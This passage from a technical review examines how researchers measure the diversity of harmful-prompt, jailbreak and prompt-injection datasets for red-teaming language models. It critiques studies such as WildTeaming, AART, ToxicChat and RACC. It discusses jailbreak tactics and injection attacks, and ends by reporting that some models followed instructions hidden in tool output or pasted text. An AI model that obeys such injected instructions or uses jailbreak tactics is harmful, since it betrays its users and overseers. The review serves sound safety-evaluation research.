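- The embedding model, with its version and length limit. When Song and colleagues compared prompts with the same request and tactic, one model gave an average similarity of 0.72 and another gave 0.68. For prompts that shared only the tactic, the order reversed, with 0.35 and 0.40.
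- The similarity threshold, how the evaluator chose it, and the results at a few other values.
- The size of the set, including the numbers of clusters, singletons and doubletons. For crowd-written prompts, the report should add the number of workers and how many prompts each one wrote.
- The median and spread of prompt lengths, with the score on a length-matched sample if the report compares sets.
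- Every filter, in order, with the number of prompts it removed.
- The person or model that assigned the labels, and how often a second labeller agreed. Asking one model repeatedly is a weak check, because the design effect applies to its answers too, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows. Five labels with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 5/4.2 = 1.2 independent ones.
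- A confidence interval and the unit of resampling. The usual bootstrap draws *n* prompts with replacement, so a typical draw contains only 63% of the original prompts, and the extra copies lower the diversity score. Drawing half the workers or seed prompts without replacement creates no copies, and for a simple average the spread of such half-samples roughly matches the standard error of the full set.

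## Log-derived, crowd-written and generated sets compared

Studies that compare prompts from different sources rarely use the same measure. Researchers have counted tactics, word sequences and keywords, mapped embeddings, and tested filters on text from a source the filters weren't trained on. Prompts from different sources also vary in topic, length, date and filtering, and any of these can make their scores differ.

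### Tactics in logs, crowd attacks and model output

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) covers all three sources. The researchers wanted to know which tactics chatbot users rely on when nobody has asked them to attack a model. They collected and labelled prompts in five steps:

1. They took single-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the response.
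2. They sent the prompts to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and kept those that drew a response the classifier Llama Guard judged harmful.
3. They read about 200 of the remaining prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand.
4. GPT-4 labelled every prompt with these tactics and any new ones it found, and wrote a definition for each new tactic.
5. They embedded the definitions and merged similar ones into clusters, using a threshold of 0.75.

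They also counted tactics in prompts from other datasets. In the table, DAN is a collection of human-written jailbreak templates, HH-RLHF refers to Anthropic's crowd-written attacks, and PAIR, TAP and PAP are methods that use a language model to rewrite a request.

| Set | Prompts | Tactics per prompt | Distinct tactics | Distinct tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 8,981 | 6.93 | 3,903 | 0.43 |
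| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 5.49 | 2,526 | 0.32 |
| Both logs | 16,854 | 6.26 | 5,688 | 0.34 |
| DAN | 666 | 6.57 | 510 | 0.77 |
| PAIR | 400 | 4.64 | 162 | 0.41 |
| TAP | 398 | 4.68 | 149 | 0.37 |
| PAP | 398 | 3.93 | 118 | 0.30 |
| HH-RLHF | 500 | 1.77 | 66 | 0.13 |

The researchers conclude that the logs contain more tactics, and more varied ones, than the other sources. The logs have 35 times as many distinct tactics as PAIR, but also 42 times as many prompts. PAIR has more distinct tactics per prompt, 0.41 to the logs' 0.34. Comparing these rates is also unfair, because the number of distinct tactics levels off as a set grows, which favors the smaller set.

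Rarefaction would settle the question, but it needs the labels of individual prompts. The published totals still give a lower bound on the average number of distinct tactics in a smaller sample. A random draw of 400 from WildChat's 8,981 prompts includes any given prompt with probability 400/8,981. Each of the 3,903 distinct tactics occurs in at least one prompt, so each has at least that chance of appearing in the draw. The draw therefore contains, on average, at least 3,903 × 400/8,981 ≈ 174 distinct tactics. The next table repeats the calculation at the size of each of the other sets.

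| Rival set | Its distinct tactics | Minimum, WildChat | Minimum, LMSYS-Chat-1M | Minimum, both logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (500 prompts) | 66 | 217 | 160 | 169 |
| PAP (398) | 118 | 173 | 128 | 134 |
| TAP (398) | 149 | 173 | 128 | 134 |
| PAIR (400) | 162 | 174 | 128 | 135 |
| DAN (666) | 510 | 289 | 214 | 225 |

If all rows use the same clusters, the logs still lead HH-RLHF and PAP after the correction for size. WildChat also leads PAIR and TAP, but it is unclear whether LMSYS-Chat-1M or the combined logs do. The true values are probably well above the minimums used here for the logs, which assume that nearly every tactic occurs only once. Tactics in the combined logs occur about 18 times on average, so the combined logs probably lead PAIR, though by an unknown margin. Their lead over DAN is doubtful because DAN's 666 templates contain more than twice the minimum for the same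 number of log prompts.

Matching the sets by total tactic uses instead weakens the result for crowdworkers. Their 500 prompts contain only 884 tactic uses, about as many as 141 log prompts. Those 141 log prompts would include at least 48 distinct tactics, compared with 66 for the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers clearly used fewer tactics per prompt, but these totals don't show that they used a smaller range of tactics overall.

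The clusters may also be too fine. If both logs were sorted into the same clusters, their separate and combined totals imply that only 741 tactics (2,526 + 3,903 − 5,688) occur in both, or 19% of WildChat's. The users of the two sites may favour different tactics, or GPT-4 may have defined the same tactic in several ways that did not merge. Later work by Bravansky and colleagues weakly supports the second explanation, because 20 features did almost as well as 500 tactic clusters.

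### Four differences besides source

Filtering is the most serious problem with the tactic counts. The researchers kept only log prompts that drew a harmful answer from Tulu2-7B, in order to remove simple prompts without a tactic. HH-RLHF includes failed attempts, and Ganguli and colleagues report that the crowdworkers rated only about 35% of their attacks as successful. Applying the same filter to the crowd-written prompts before counting tactics would show how much of the gap between 6.26 and 1.77 comes from selection.

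The labelling scheme also favours the logs, because all 35 initial tactics came from log prompts. GPT-4 could add others, but its examples all came from the logs. Many of the tactics are features of style, format or genre, so a request for an explicit story may be labelled as fictional framing even if the user wasn't trying to get past a refusal.

Longer prompts have more room for such features, and the crowd-written ones are short. The date also matters, because the crowdworkers finished by 2022, before users began to share jailbreaks for ChatGPT. Two other safety-training sets had similarly low counts at the same size (66 and 84 distinct tactics in 500 prompts), so the crowdworkers were not simply less inventive than later users.

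Even so, the crowd data lack at least one important tactic. Ganguli and colleagues report that the released data contain no attacks that ask a model to play a malevolent character, though they got harmful output this way in their own attacks on the models.

Song and colleagues later applied rarefaction to the output of automated red teaming, which corrects for sample size. But they compared only generators with each other, so the ranking of log-derived, crowd-written and generated sets still depends on the 2024 counts.

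### Wording of crowd-written and generated questions

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared crowd-written and generated sets of equal size. The crowd-written set was the 2,598 opening questions in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data (BAD), in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots. The generated sets were 2,598 questions from each of two versions of the language model Gopher, with 280 billion and 7 billion parameters.

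The zero-shot generator's prompt was only the start of a list of questions to ask someone. The few-shot generator's prompt also included five earlier questions, chosen mostly from those that had drawn offensive replies. A third generator was trained with reinforcement learning to provoke such replies.

The table gives three measures of how varied the wording is. Perez and colleagues calculated Self-BLEU by taking each question's highest BLEU score against 1,000 sampled questions, so a lower value means more variety. The other two measures use three-word sequences, and a higher value on them means more variety.

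| Set | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU | Different sequences | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAD, crowd-written | 35.6% | 48.5 | 69.1% | 9.25 |
| 280B, zero-shot | 2.3% | 42.3 | 70.5% | 9.20 |
| 280B, few-shot | 7.1% | 44.3 | 66.8% | 9.08 |
| 280B, reinforcement learning | 18.9% | 84.4 | 23.3% | 6.81 |
| 7B, few-shot | 36.1% | 33.7 | 79.1% | 9.40 |

The reinforcement-learning row shows the version with the weakest penalty for drifting from its starting point. That version provoked offensive replies most often (42%), but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

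Perez and colleagues state that all the measures suggest similar trends, which is true for the generators but not for the position of the crowd-written set, BAD. Ranked with the six sets from the larger model, BAD comes third by Self-BLEU, second by the share of different sequences and first by entropy. Question length may be the reason, because the sets were matched on size but not on length. Longer questions contain more sequences, which tends to raise entropy and lower the share that are different.

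Most of the generated questions are not harmful prompts. A classifier labelled 2.3% of the larger model's zero-shot questions offensive, compared with 35.6% of BAD. Part of the generated set's variety therefore comes from off-topic questions, such as ordinary conversation starters about jobs, films and holidays.

The smaller model's few-shot set is the best one to compare with BAD, because it has the same number of questions and almost the same share of offensive ones. It is more varied than BAD on all three measures, which is good evidence that generated questions can match or exceed crowd-written ones in variety of wording. This doesn't show that they request a wider range of harms, since a question can be offensive without requesting anything forbidden, and nobody matched the two sets by topic.

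AdvBench, which has many near-duplicates, is also a generated set, but its generator drew on a pool of only 50 examples, while the generator of the few-shot questions drew on 500,000. Generated sets can therefore be made in very different ways, and Ma and colleagues later found wide differences between newer models too.

Perez and colleagues also looked for content that the crowdworkers had missed. They found that 35 of the 100 noun phrases in generated questions that most often led to offensive replies never occurred in the human messages in BAD. They did not count the phrases from BAD that were missing from the generated questions. Some new phrases were to be expected among half a million generated questions.

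Two later papers built on this work but did not repeat the comparison with people. *No Offense Taken* (2023) applied similar generators to another chatbot, BlenderBot. Zero-shot questions again had the lowest Self-BLEU, but they provoked fewer offensive replies than questions from the other methods. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) improved the measurement by averaging Self-BLEU over 100 random subsets of equal size instead of using one, as earlier work had.

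### Maps of crowd-written attacks

Ganguli and colleagues mapped the content of their crowd-written attacks. They averaged the internal vectors of a 52-billion-parameter model over each transcript, reduced the averages to two dimensions with UMAP, and labelled the visible clusters by hand. They found some expected clusters, such as requests for discriminatory remarks, and some unexpected ones, including a small cluster on animal abuse and a cluster of 916 attempts to obtain personal information.

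The map helps find such groups, but it doesn't measure the set's diversity. Its vectors represent whole transcripts, including the chatbot's replies, so two identical requests can appear in different places if one was refused. The map also shows only one set. Ganguli and colleagues planned to compare manual and automated red teaming in later work.

Reviewers separately assigned up to two of 20 topic tags to each of 1,000 attacks. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common. The tag "Other" was frequent, so the list missed much of what the workers tried.

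Researchers could see gaps only by comparing the data with something outside it. Ganguli and colleagues knew their models could write code, yet they found no attack that asked for harmful code. They also note that they did not uncover or consider copyright, a category from earlier work on image generators, but HarmBench has many behaviours on it.

Some of the data's repetition comes from how workers were paid. They received a fixed payment for each set of five conversations, and some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another, each starting with a different letter. The workers also differed from the general population. Of the 115 who answered a survey, none was under 25, and 66% had a college degree, twice the US share.

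Much of the mean similarity that Diao and colleagues later computed for this set may reflect the type of text, so it doesn't show how much the crowdworkers repeated themselves.

Researchers still infer coverage from plots of prompts. *SoSBench* (2025) introduces 3,000 generated prompts in six scientific domains and plots them beside AdvBench and StrongREJECT. The researchers observe that neither older benchmark covers most of the regions that SoSBench occupies, and they take this as a sign of its uniqueness. But SoSBench has 3.6 times as many prompts as the other two combined and concentrates on science, so it would fill new regions even if its prompts were repetitive. The comparison also needs to include how much of AdvBench's region SoSBench leaves empty.

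*Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) makes a similar comparison quantitatively. The researchers had a language model write harmful comments in the voice of invented users, then compared these comments with eight existing datasets on mean pairwise distance and hull area (the area inside an outline drawn around all of a dataset's points). They report that the generated comments had broader coverage than most of the existing datasets.

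Hull area is a weak measure of coverage because it depends only on the outermost points. A dataset with 997 copies of one comment and three distant outliers can have the same hull area as 1,000 comments spread evenly over the triangle those outliers form. A larger dataset is also more likely to include outliers.

In the same paper, when GPT-4o wrote the prompts, adding invented users restored much of the vocabulary and range of categories that a refusal-prone baseline had lacked. A generator that declines to write about certain harms can leave gaps that the dataset's builder may mistake for a lack of ideas.

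### Concept coverage in AART

*AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline for generating test prompts for a specific application. In the demonstration, a language model listed dangerous activities, text formats and world regions, then wrote prompts that combined entries from the three lists. To compare sources, Radharapu and colleagues counted how often words from the lists appeared in the generated prompts and in older datasets.

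| Set | Source | Prompts | Activities | Formats | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AART | generated | 3,269 | 38.4% | 14.8% | 41.0% |
| Adapted from Perez and colleagues | generated | 3,899 | 21.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Anthropic | crowd-written | 38,961 | 3.2% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| BAD | crowd-written | 2,361 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 2.7% |

The comparison is circular because the keyword lists used for scoring are the same ones AART used to write its prompts. The researchers did not revise the lists, which include "circuses" and "landfills" as dangerous activities. Crowdworkers had no reason to mention these, or to name a region of the world. A keyword list based on the crowdworkers' favourite subjects, such as insults and discrimination, would probably have reversed the ranking.

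The adapted generator is a partial control because its instructions also asked about dangerous and illegal activities but did not include the lists. Its prompts mention the activities more than six times as often as Anthropic's, so differences in instructions explain at least part of the gap between AART and the crowd-written prompts. The generator scored zero for regions because its instructions did not ask for any.

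These percentages also don't measure how much of a list a set covers. A set in which every prompt mentioned fraud would score 100% for activities while covering only one of them. In AART's prompts, the five most common regions account for 53.4% of all regional mentions, and 13 text formats appear in only one prompt each. Radharapu and colleagues report these imbalances and suggest correcting them by changing the lists or the sampling.

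Keyword matching also misses many relevant prompts, such as "Write a poem" when the keyword is "poems". When Radharapu and colleagues read 120 AART prompts, they found the intended activity in 99.2% and the intended region in 96.7%, far above the automatic counts. They did not report such a check for the crowd-written sets, whose true rates could also be several times higher than the automatic counts.

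The later taxonomies by Xie and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues would allow a fairer comparison. Their audits compare benchmarks and pooled datasets, so someone would still have to apply the taxonomies to each source separately.

### Filters trained on other text

A filter's errors can also indicate how different two sources are. If a filter trained on one fails to recognise harm in the other, the sources differ in some way that matters for filtering. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 10,166 prompts that users had sent to the chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in spring 2023. Four of the researchers labelled the prompts after an automatic tool had set aside those very unlikely to be toxic. They judged 7.10% toxic and 1.75% jailbreaks.

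They then trained the same small model, RoBERTa-base, on several older datasets and on half of ToxicChat, and tested each version on the other half. Recall is the share of toxic prompts that the model catches, and precision is the share of the prompts it flags that are toxic. F1 combines the two.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
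| ToxiGen (generated statements) | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 80.0 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (web text) | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| ConvAbuse (chatbot conversations) | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 32.3 |
| Six older datasets combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

The best older dataset was made of conversations with chatbots, which suggests that the setting matters. Combining six datasets did not help, so adding variety did not make up for using the wrong kind of text. ToxiGen gave nearly the same recall on jailbreaks as ToxicChat, but the filter trained on it flagged about three prompts for every toxic prompt in the test data, and four-fifths of those flags were false.

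The gap in F1 reflects differences in labelling as well as in the texts, because the older datasets define toxicity in their own ways, while the same people labelled both halves of ToxicChat. Copies of popular jailbreaks may also have ended up in both halves, because Lin and colleagues split the prompts at random. The experiment shows that chatbot prompts differ from comments, web text and statements about social groups. It doesn't show whether crowd-written attacks would have trained a better filter, because none of the older datasets is a crowd-written or generated set of requests to a chatbot.

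Selecting harmful prompts from logs with a moderation tool can miss most of them. When Lin and colleagues ran existing tools on ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 11.7% of the toxic prompts and 10.5% of the jailbreaks. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* used OpenAI's tool for its first selection. It reduced the problem by also keeping conversations in which only the response was flagged, but its 16,854 prompts may still mainly represent what the tool detects.

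These figures describe a version from 2023, so they can't represent current filters. Two moderation tools later disagreed on WildChat, which suggests that the problem persisted.

### Attempts to match the sources

A fair test would compare prompts that differ only in who or what wrote them. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) comes close, but with posts rather than prompts. The researchers took 200 harmful posts from the message board 4chan and had uncensored language models rewrite them while keeping the meaning as close as possible. OpenAI's moderation tool still classed 184 of the rewrites as harmful. Tests on these pairs showed no significant differences, and the researchers concluded that they could use generated text in their experiments.

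The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two kinds of text are equivalent, because the comparison could miss a moderate effect. If a model treated the two versions differently in 20% of the pairs, the 95% interval for the difference in rates would extend about 6 percentage points to either side. Dropping the 16 rewrites that the tool no longer flagged also made the remaining pairs more alike.

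This design is narrower in scope than a comparison of datasets. Rewriting holds the content constant, so the design can show whether machine phrasing changes a model's behaviour, but not whether a model choosing its own subjects would cover as many as people do.

None of the other comparisons matches topic, size and length at once. Perez and colleagues matched the number of questions, and *AART* gave the adapted generator a topic close to AART's own. Length is the easiest of the three to overlook. Bennion and colleagues attribute the large differences in prompt length among their five benchmarks to purpose, with short prompts used to probe specific weaknesses and long ones to test behaviour in detailed scenarios.

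For a matched comparison, researchers could draw equal numbers of prompts from each source within every combination of harm category and length band. People who don't know the source of each prompt could then label its request and tactic, using lists of labels that weren't taken from any of the sets. The researchers would have to measure category balance before matching, because matching makes it identical across sources.

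### Where the measures disagree

How diverse a log looks depends on whether one counts harm categories or tactics. Most of the harmful prompts that *You Shouldn't Have Asked* drew from LMSYS-Chat-1M fall into a few categories of hateful and sexual content. By the 2024 count, however, the flagged prompts from the same log contain more than 2,500 distinct tactics.

Logs can be narrow in topic but varied in tactic because many users want the same few kinds of content, and those who meet a refusal try again in another way or copy a text that worked for someone else. Filtering for successful prompts then removes many of the plain requests, which increases the apparent variety of tactics but does little to broaden the topics. It is uncertain whether the logs are also varied in wording, because these studies report no word-overlap score for the logs' harmful prompts. Widely copied jailbreaks would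 reduce that variety.

Embedding similarity and tactic counts can also disagree about generated prompts. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* describes a generator that builds attacks from tactics found in the logs. The researchers compared it with two other methods on 159 HarmBench behaviours. The table shows the successful attacks on one model, Vicuna-7B.

| Method | Mean similarity of all successful attacks | Distinct tactics |
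|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 0.527 | 55 |
| PAIR | 0.530 | 27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.969 | 36 |

WildTeaming and PAIR have almost the same mean similarity, but WildTeaming has twice as many tactics. All methods start from the same 159 requests, and the differences between these requests probably dominate the similarity score. AutoDAN's prompts are nearly identical to each other but contain more tactics than PAIR's. AutoDAN starts from human-written jailbreaks, so a long text shared by all its prompts could contain many tactics.

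The comparison of tactics somewhat favours WildTeaming, because its generator draws on the same pool of tactics that the labelling method produced. The disagreement also appears between PAIR and AutoDAN, which don't use that pool, so it doesn't depend on this advantage.

### What each comparison measured

The final table collects the evidence on each source, including results from earlier sections. "Confounded" means that someone has measured the property, but another difference could explain the result. Every measurement in the table is confounded. "Not measured" means that none of the studies discussed here measured the property for harmful prompts. The table excludes the many results for ordinary chat.

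| Measure | Log-derived | Crowd-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Not measured | Confounded by topic and length (Perez and colleagues) | Confounded by topic and length (Perez and colleagues) |
| Embedding spread | Not measured | Confounded by type of text (Diao and colleagues) | Confounded by shared sentence frames (Golchin and Wetter) |
| Category balance | Confounded by the moderation filter (Zhao, Ren and colleagues) | Confounded by a tag list with a large "Other" (Ganguli and colleagues) | Confounded by scoring with the generator's own lists (Radharapu and colleagues) |
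| Tactics | Confounded by the filter for successful prompts (*WILDTEAMING at Scale*) | Confounded by date, length and lack of the same filter (*WILDTEAMING at Scale*) | Confounded by sample size and labels based on logs (*WILDTEAMING at Scale*) |
| Distance to traffic | Not measured | Not measured | Confounded by narrow topic and a reference of ordinary use (Kaur) |

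## Whether diversity scores predict better tests and better training

A higher diversity score is useful only if test sets with higher scores find more of a model's weaknesses, or if training on higher-scoring data makes the model fail less often. Most evidence on either point is indirect, because datasets that differ in diversity usually also differ in size, quality or style.

### The weakest attack class

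A test overstates a model's robustness if it omits the kind of attack that the model handles worst. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, write this as an inequality. They study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or e-mail that an AI agent reads, but the argument also applies to harmful prompts. Let *C* be all classes of attack, *S* the classes in the test, and *R*(*c*) the share of cases in which the model withstands the best attacker who uses only class *c*. Then

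min *R*(*c*) over *S* ≥ min *R*(*c*) over *C*

Suppose a model withstands 95% of role-play attacks, 92% of attacks in slang and 40% of attacks in a language it knows poorly. If a test includes only the first two classes, the lowest rate it finds is 92%, and adding another thousand role-play prompts would not reveal the weakness in the third.

Class coverage therefore matters more here than average spread. Adding ten prompts in the missing language to a set of 1,000 would hardly change the mean similarity, but it would raise class coverage from two-thirds to 100%.

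A test can cover a class without exploring it well. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind report in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one specific technique. They infer that a general search does not fully explore each technique.

The lowest refusal rate observed in any category can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a model refuses 90% of prompts in each of 44 categories, and the test has ten independent prompts per category. There is a 96% chance that at least one category will have three or more failures, and therefore an observed refusal rate of 70% or less. An evaluator should retest the lowest-scoring category with new prompts before reporting it as a weakness.

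Attack success and coverage can rank the same attackers differently. On the AgentDojo benchmark, Damianakis and Psounis compared their own broad search with CtH, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. With equal compute, CtH succeeded in 84.1% of scenarios and the broad search in 42.9%. But CtH's successes used 21 of the 34 techniques in the taxonomy, while the broad search's used 31. With 98 successes from each, CtH averaged 16.5 techniques and the broad search 22.9. The same taxonomy guided the broad search, so some of its lead in coverage follows from the design, as in *AART*.

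### Coverage inside the tested model

Instead of using an outside list of classes, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, measure coverage with the tested model's hidden states, which are the vectors it computes while reading a prompt. The method has four steps:

1. Run 100 harmful calibration prompts, balanced across categories, through the model and record the hidden states in its middle layers.
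2. Subtract the mean *μ* and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. Keep the first 64 directions, *v*₁ to *v*₆₄.
3. For every test prompt *x* with hidden state *h*(*x*), compute its activation along each direction, *f*ⱼ(*x*) = *v*ⱼ · (*h*(*x*) − *μ*).
4. Compute six coverage figures from these activations.

Three of the figures measure directions separately: the share of directions that at least one prompt activates above a threshold, the share that rank among some prompt's two strongest, and the share of intensity ranges that the prompts reach, with ten ranges per direction. The other three measure combinations of directions: the share of pairs that a single prompt activates together, the share of 32 clusters of calibration prompts that the test prompts reach, and the share of those clusters that have a test prompt far from the centre.

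Wei and colleagues compared these figures with five neuron-level criteria, which software testers developed for smaller networks and which track the activity of individual units. They started with a plain set of harmful prompts and added the same number of prompts, one kind at a time. The table shows the average change in each group of criteria across three models with about seven billion parameters.

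| Prompts added | RACC, SORRY-Bench | Neurons, SORRY-Bench | RACC, ORBench-Toxic | Neurons, ORBench-Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

Harmless prompts raised the neuron-level average more than anything else did, so the average is a poor guide to the quality of a safety test. However, it combines very different results. On ORBench-Toxic, harmless prompts raised two of the five criteria by more than 80%, but raised the share of active neurons, which was already close to 100%, by only 0.07%.

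RACC is only partly resistant to rewording. On ORBench-Toxic, paraphrases raised the score about 60% as much as new harmful prompts did. For one of the models, Vicuna-7B, jailbreaks raised the score on SORRY-Bench no more than ordinary harmful prompts did.

A second experiment kept each set at 100 prompts and varied the number of harm categories. Compared with sets covering two categories, RACC was 21% higher for sets covering five and 52% higher for sets covering ten, while the neuron-level average was 4% lower and 1% higher, respectively. This is controlled evidence that RACC depends on the breadth of a set as well as its size.

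The score also depends on what the calibration set contains. Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on two categories and then scored 100-prompt sets that each spanned two categories. Compared with sets that shared both categories with the calibration prompts, sets that shared only one scored 10% lower and sets that shared neither scored 25% lower. They take this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts, but it also means that a harm missing from the calibration set adds little to the score, as with a fixed taxonomy. And because all the calibration prompts are harmful, the directions reflect whatever varies most among them, which could include length and style as well as the kind of harm.

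The best evidence that RACC leads to better tests comes from a selection task. Wei and colleagues mixed successful and failed attacks, grouped them into batches and used each measure to choose which batches to take first. The first half of the batches chosen with the versions of RACC contained 110 to 115 successful attacks on average, compared with 89 for the neuron-level criteria, and covered 37 to 38 of 44 categories, compared with 33. The area under the curve of successes was 0.66 to 0.70 for RACC and 0.56 for the neuron-level criteria, where a random order would give about 0.5.

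Wei and colleagues selected and tested the attacks on the same model, so this result doesn't show that the chosen prompts would expose more weaknesses in another model. RACC also needs access to hidden states, which outside evaluators of closed models lack. Its scores are also hard to compare between models. With the fixed thresholds, the plain SORRY-Bench set already activated 99% of the directions in Qwen2.5-7B but only 53% in Vicuna-7B.

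### Failure rates by share of training data

If coverage helps training, a model should fail more often on harms that are rare in its training data. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, report figures that allow a rough check. They used versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B without built-in refusals and trained each model on about 7,400 examples pairing a prompt with a safe answer and an unsafe one. The standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), teaches a model to prefer the safe answer. Their method uses the same data but presents it in three stages, roughly from easy to hard.

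The test prompts came from AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. GPT-4o-mini sorted the prompts into categories and judged the answers. The failure rate is the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer, pooled over the three models.

| Category | Share of test | Share of training | Failures, standard | Failures, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment, violence | 17.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
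| Illegal activity | 24.8% | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 11.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Privacy violation | 3.4% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Economic harm | 7.6% | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Fraud, deception | 6.4% | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware, cyberattacks | 11.8% | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Adult sexual content | 3.9% | 2.1% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Political campaigning | 3.9% | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
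| Unqualified professional advice | 3.2% | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Child sexual abuse | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Malware fits the expectation that models fail more often on categories that are rare in training. It was rare in the training data but common in the test, and the models failed on 24.2% of its prompts under standard training. But they also failed on 21.6% of the prompts about illegal activity, which made up over a quarter of the training data. Hate and violence had almost the same share of the training data but a third of the failure rate. The models had no failures on child sexual abuse, the rarest category.

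Across the 11 categories, the rank correlation between a category's share of the training data and its failure rate is −0.34. Leaving out child sexual abuse changes the correlation to −0.78, so its strength depends heavily on that one category. Kumar and colleagues pooled all the categories with less than 5% of the training data and found a failure rate of 29.7%, compared with 16.5% for the rest. The 16.5% includes a group labelled "Other", whose prompts are not clearly harmful and whose failure rate was 51.8%. Without that group, the rate would be 13.8%.

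Rare categories do worse overall, but a category's share of the data doesn't explain its failure rate. Some categories may have harder test prompts. The test prompts may also be worded differently from the training prompts on the same harm. A classifier distinguished the training prompts from each benchmark's prompts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00. The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random training prompt, so 0.5 is chance. AdvBench also contains near-duplicates, so one weakness may count as several failures.

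The last column is harder to explain as a simple effect of coverage. With the easy-to-hard method, the failure rate for the rare categories was 7.5%, less than half the rate for the common ones under standard training. Both methods use the same prompts, so any diversity score computed from the data alone would be essentially the same for both and couldn't predict a difference caused by the training method.

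The amount of data can also matter more than its composition. Kumar and colleagues repeated the easy-to-hard training with a random half of the examples from each stage, which left the mix roughly unchanged. Averaged over the three benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's failure rate rose from 4% to 46%, while Llama-3-8B's rose only from 11% to 12%. These are single runs, but they show that a comparison between a large, varied set and a small, narrow one could easily measure the effect of size rather than variety.

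### Training on one attacker and testing with another

In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model to refuse one attack method's prompts protects it against another's. They trained each copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to refuse prompts from one method, then attacked it with 1,024 prompts from each method.

Two of the methods, GFN and Stable-GFN, use generative flow networks, which train an attacker to produce prompts in proportion to their reward rather than repeat the highest-reward prompt. Kwon and colleagues measured diversity by clustering each method's successful prompts at a similarity threshold of 0.7 and counting the clusters, which they called "unique attacks".

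| Source of training prompts | Its unique attacks | Its success before training | Stable-GFN's success after training | GFN's success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFN | 18 | 93.8% | 22.5% | 4.7% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 66.1% | 83.2% | 64.1% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 7.4% | 56.3% | 19.9% |
| Stable-GFN | 134 | 92.6% | 0.8% | 0.03% |

The comparison between GFN and Stable-GFN supports the idea that more diverse attacks make better tests and better training data. Both methods trained the same small attacker model and had similar success rates, but Stable-GFN's attacks formed over seven times as many clusters. Stable-GFN's attacks succeeded 22.5% of the time against the model trained on GFN's prompts, while GFN's succeeded only 0.03% of the time against the model trained on Stable-GFN's. But Stable-GFN also screens out text that isn't fluent, so its prompts differ in quality as well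 as diversity.

Across the four sources of training prompts, the number of unique attacks does not predict which defences work best. GFN had the fewest, yet training on its prompts protected against Stable-GFN far better than training on those from Rainbow Teaming or Jailbreak-R1. This is likely because GFN and Stable-GFN are related methods that train the same attacker, so they probably produce similar prompts. A narrow training set can still protect well against an attacker similar to the one that produced it.

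The count also mixes diversity with success. Only about 75 of Jailbreak-R1's 1,024 prompts succeeded, so it could not have scored much above 75 however varied its prompts were, and nearly every success did form its own cluster. The comparison also leaves out harmless prompts. A model that had learned to refuse almost everything would have very low attack success too, so an evaluator would need to check whether the model still answers harmless prompts before crediting diversity.

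### Training on attacks that follow two templates

Narrow training data can make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. Damianakis and Psounis describe a case from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He and colleagues, 2026) in which developers added generated prompt injections to a model's training data, most of them clustered on two templates. The success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. He and colleagues conclude that such training must also cover distinct strategies.

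A shortage of data can't explain the rise, because the training set grew. But the two figures compare adding narrow data with adding none, so they don't show what the same number of varied attacks would have done. The effect is also modest. If the figures come from two separate samples of independent attacks, each sample would need about 620 attacks for a five-point difference to be clearly beyond chance, and that calculation ignores variation between training runs.

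Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Damianakis and Psounis also cite, gives a similar example. Training early versions of the model to recognise instructions hidden in tool output made them more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted.

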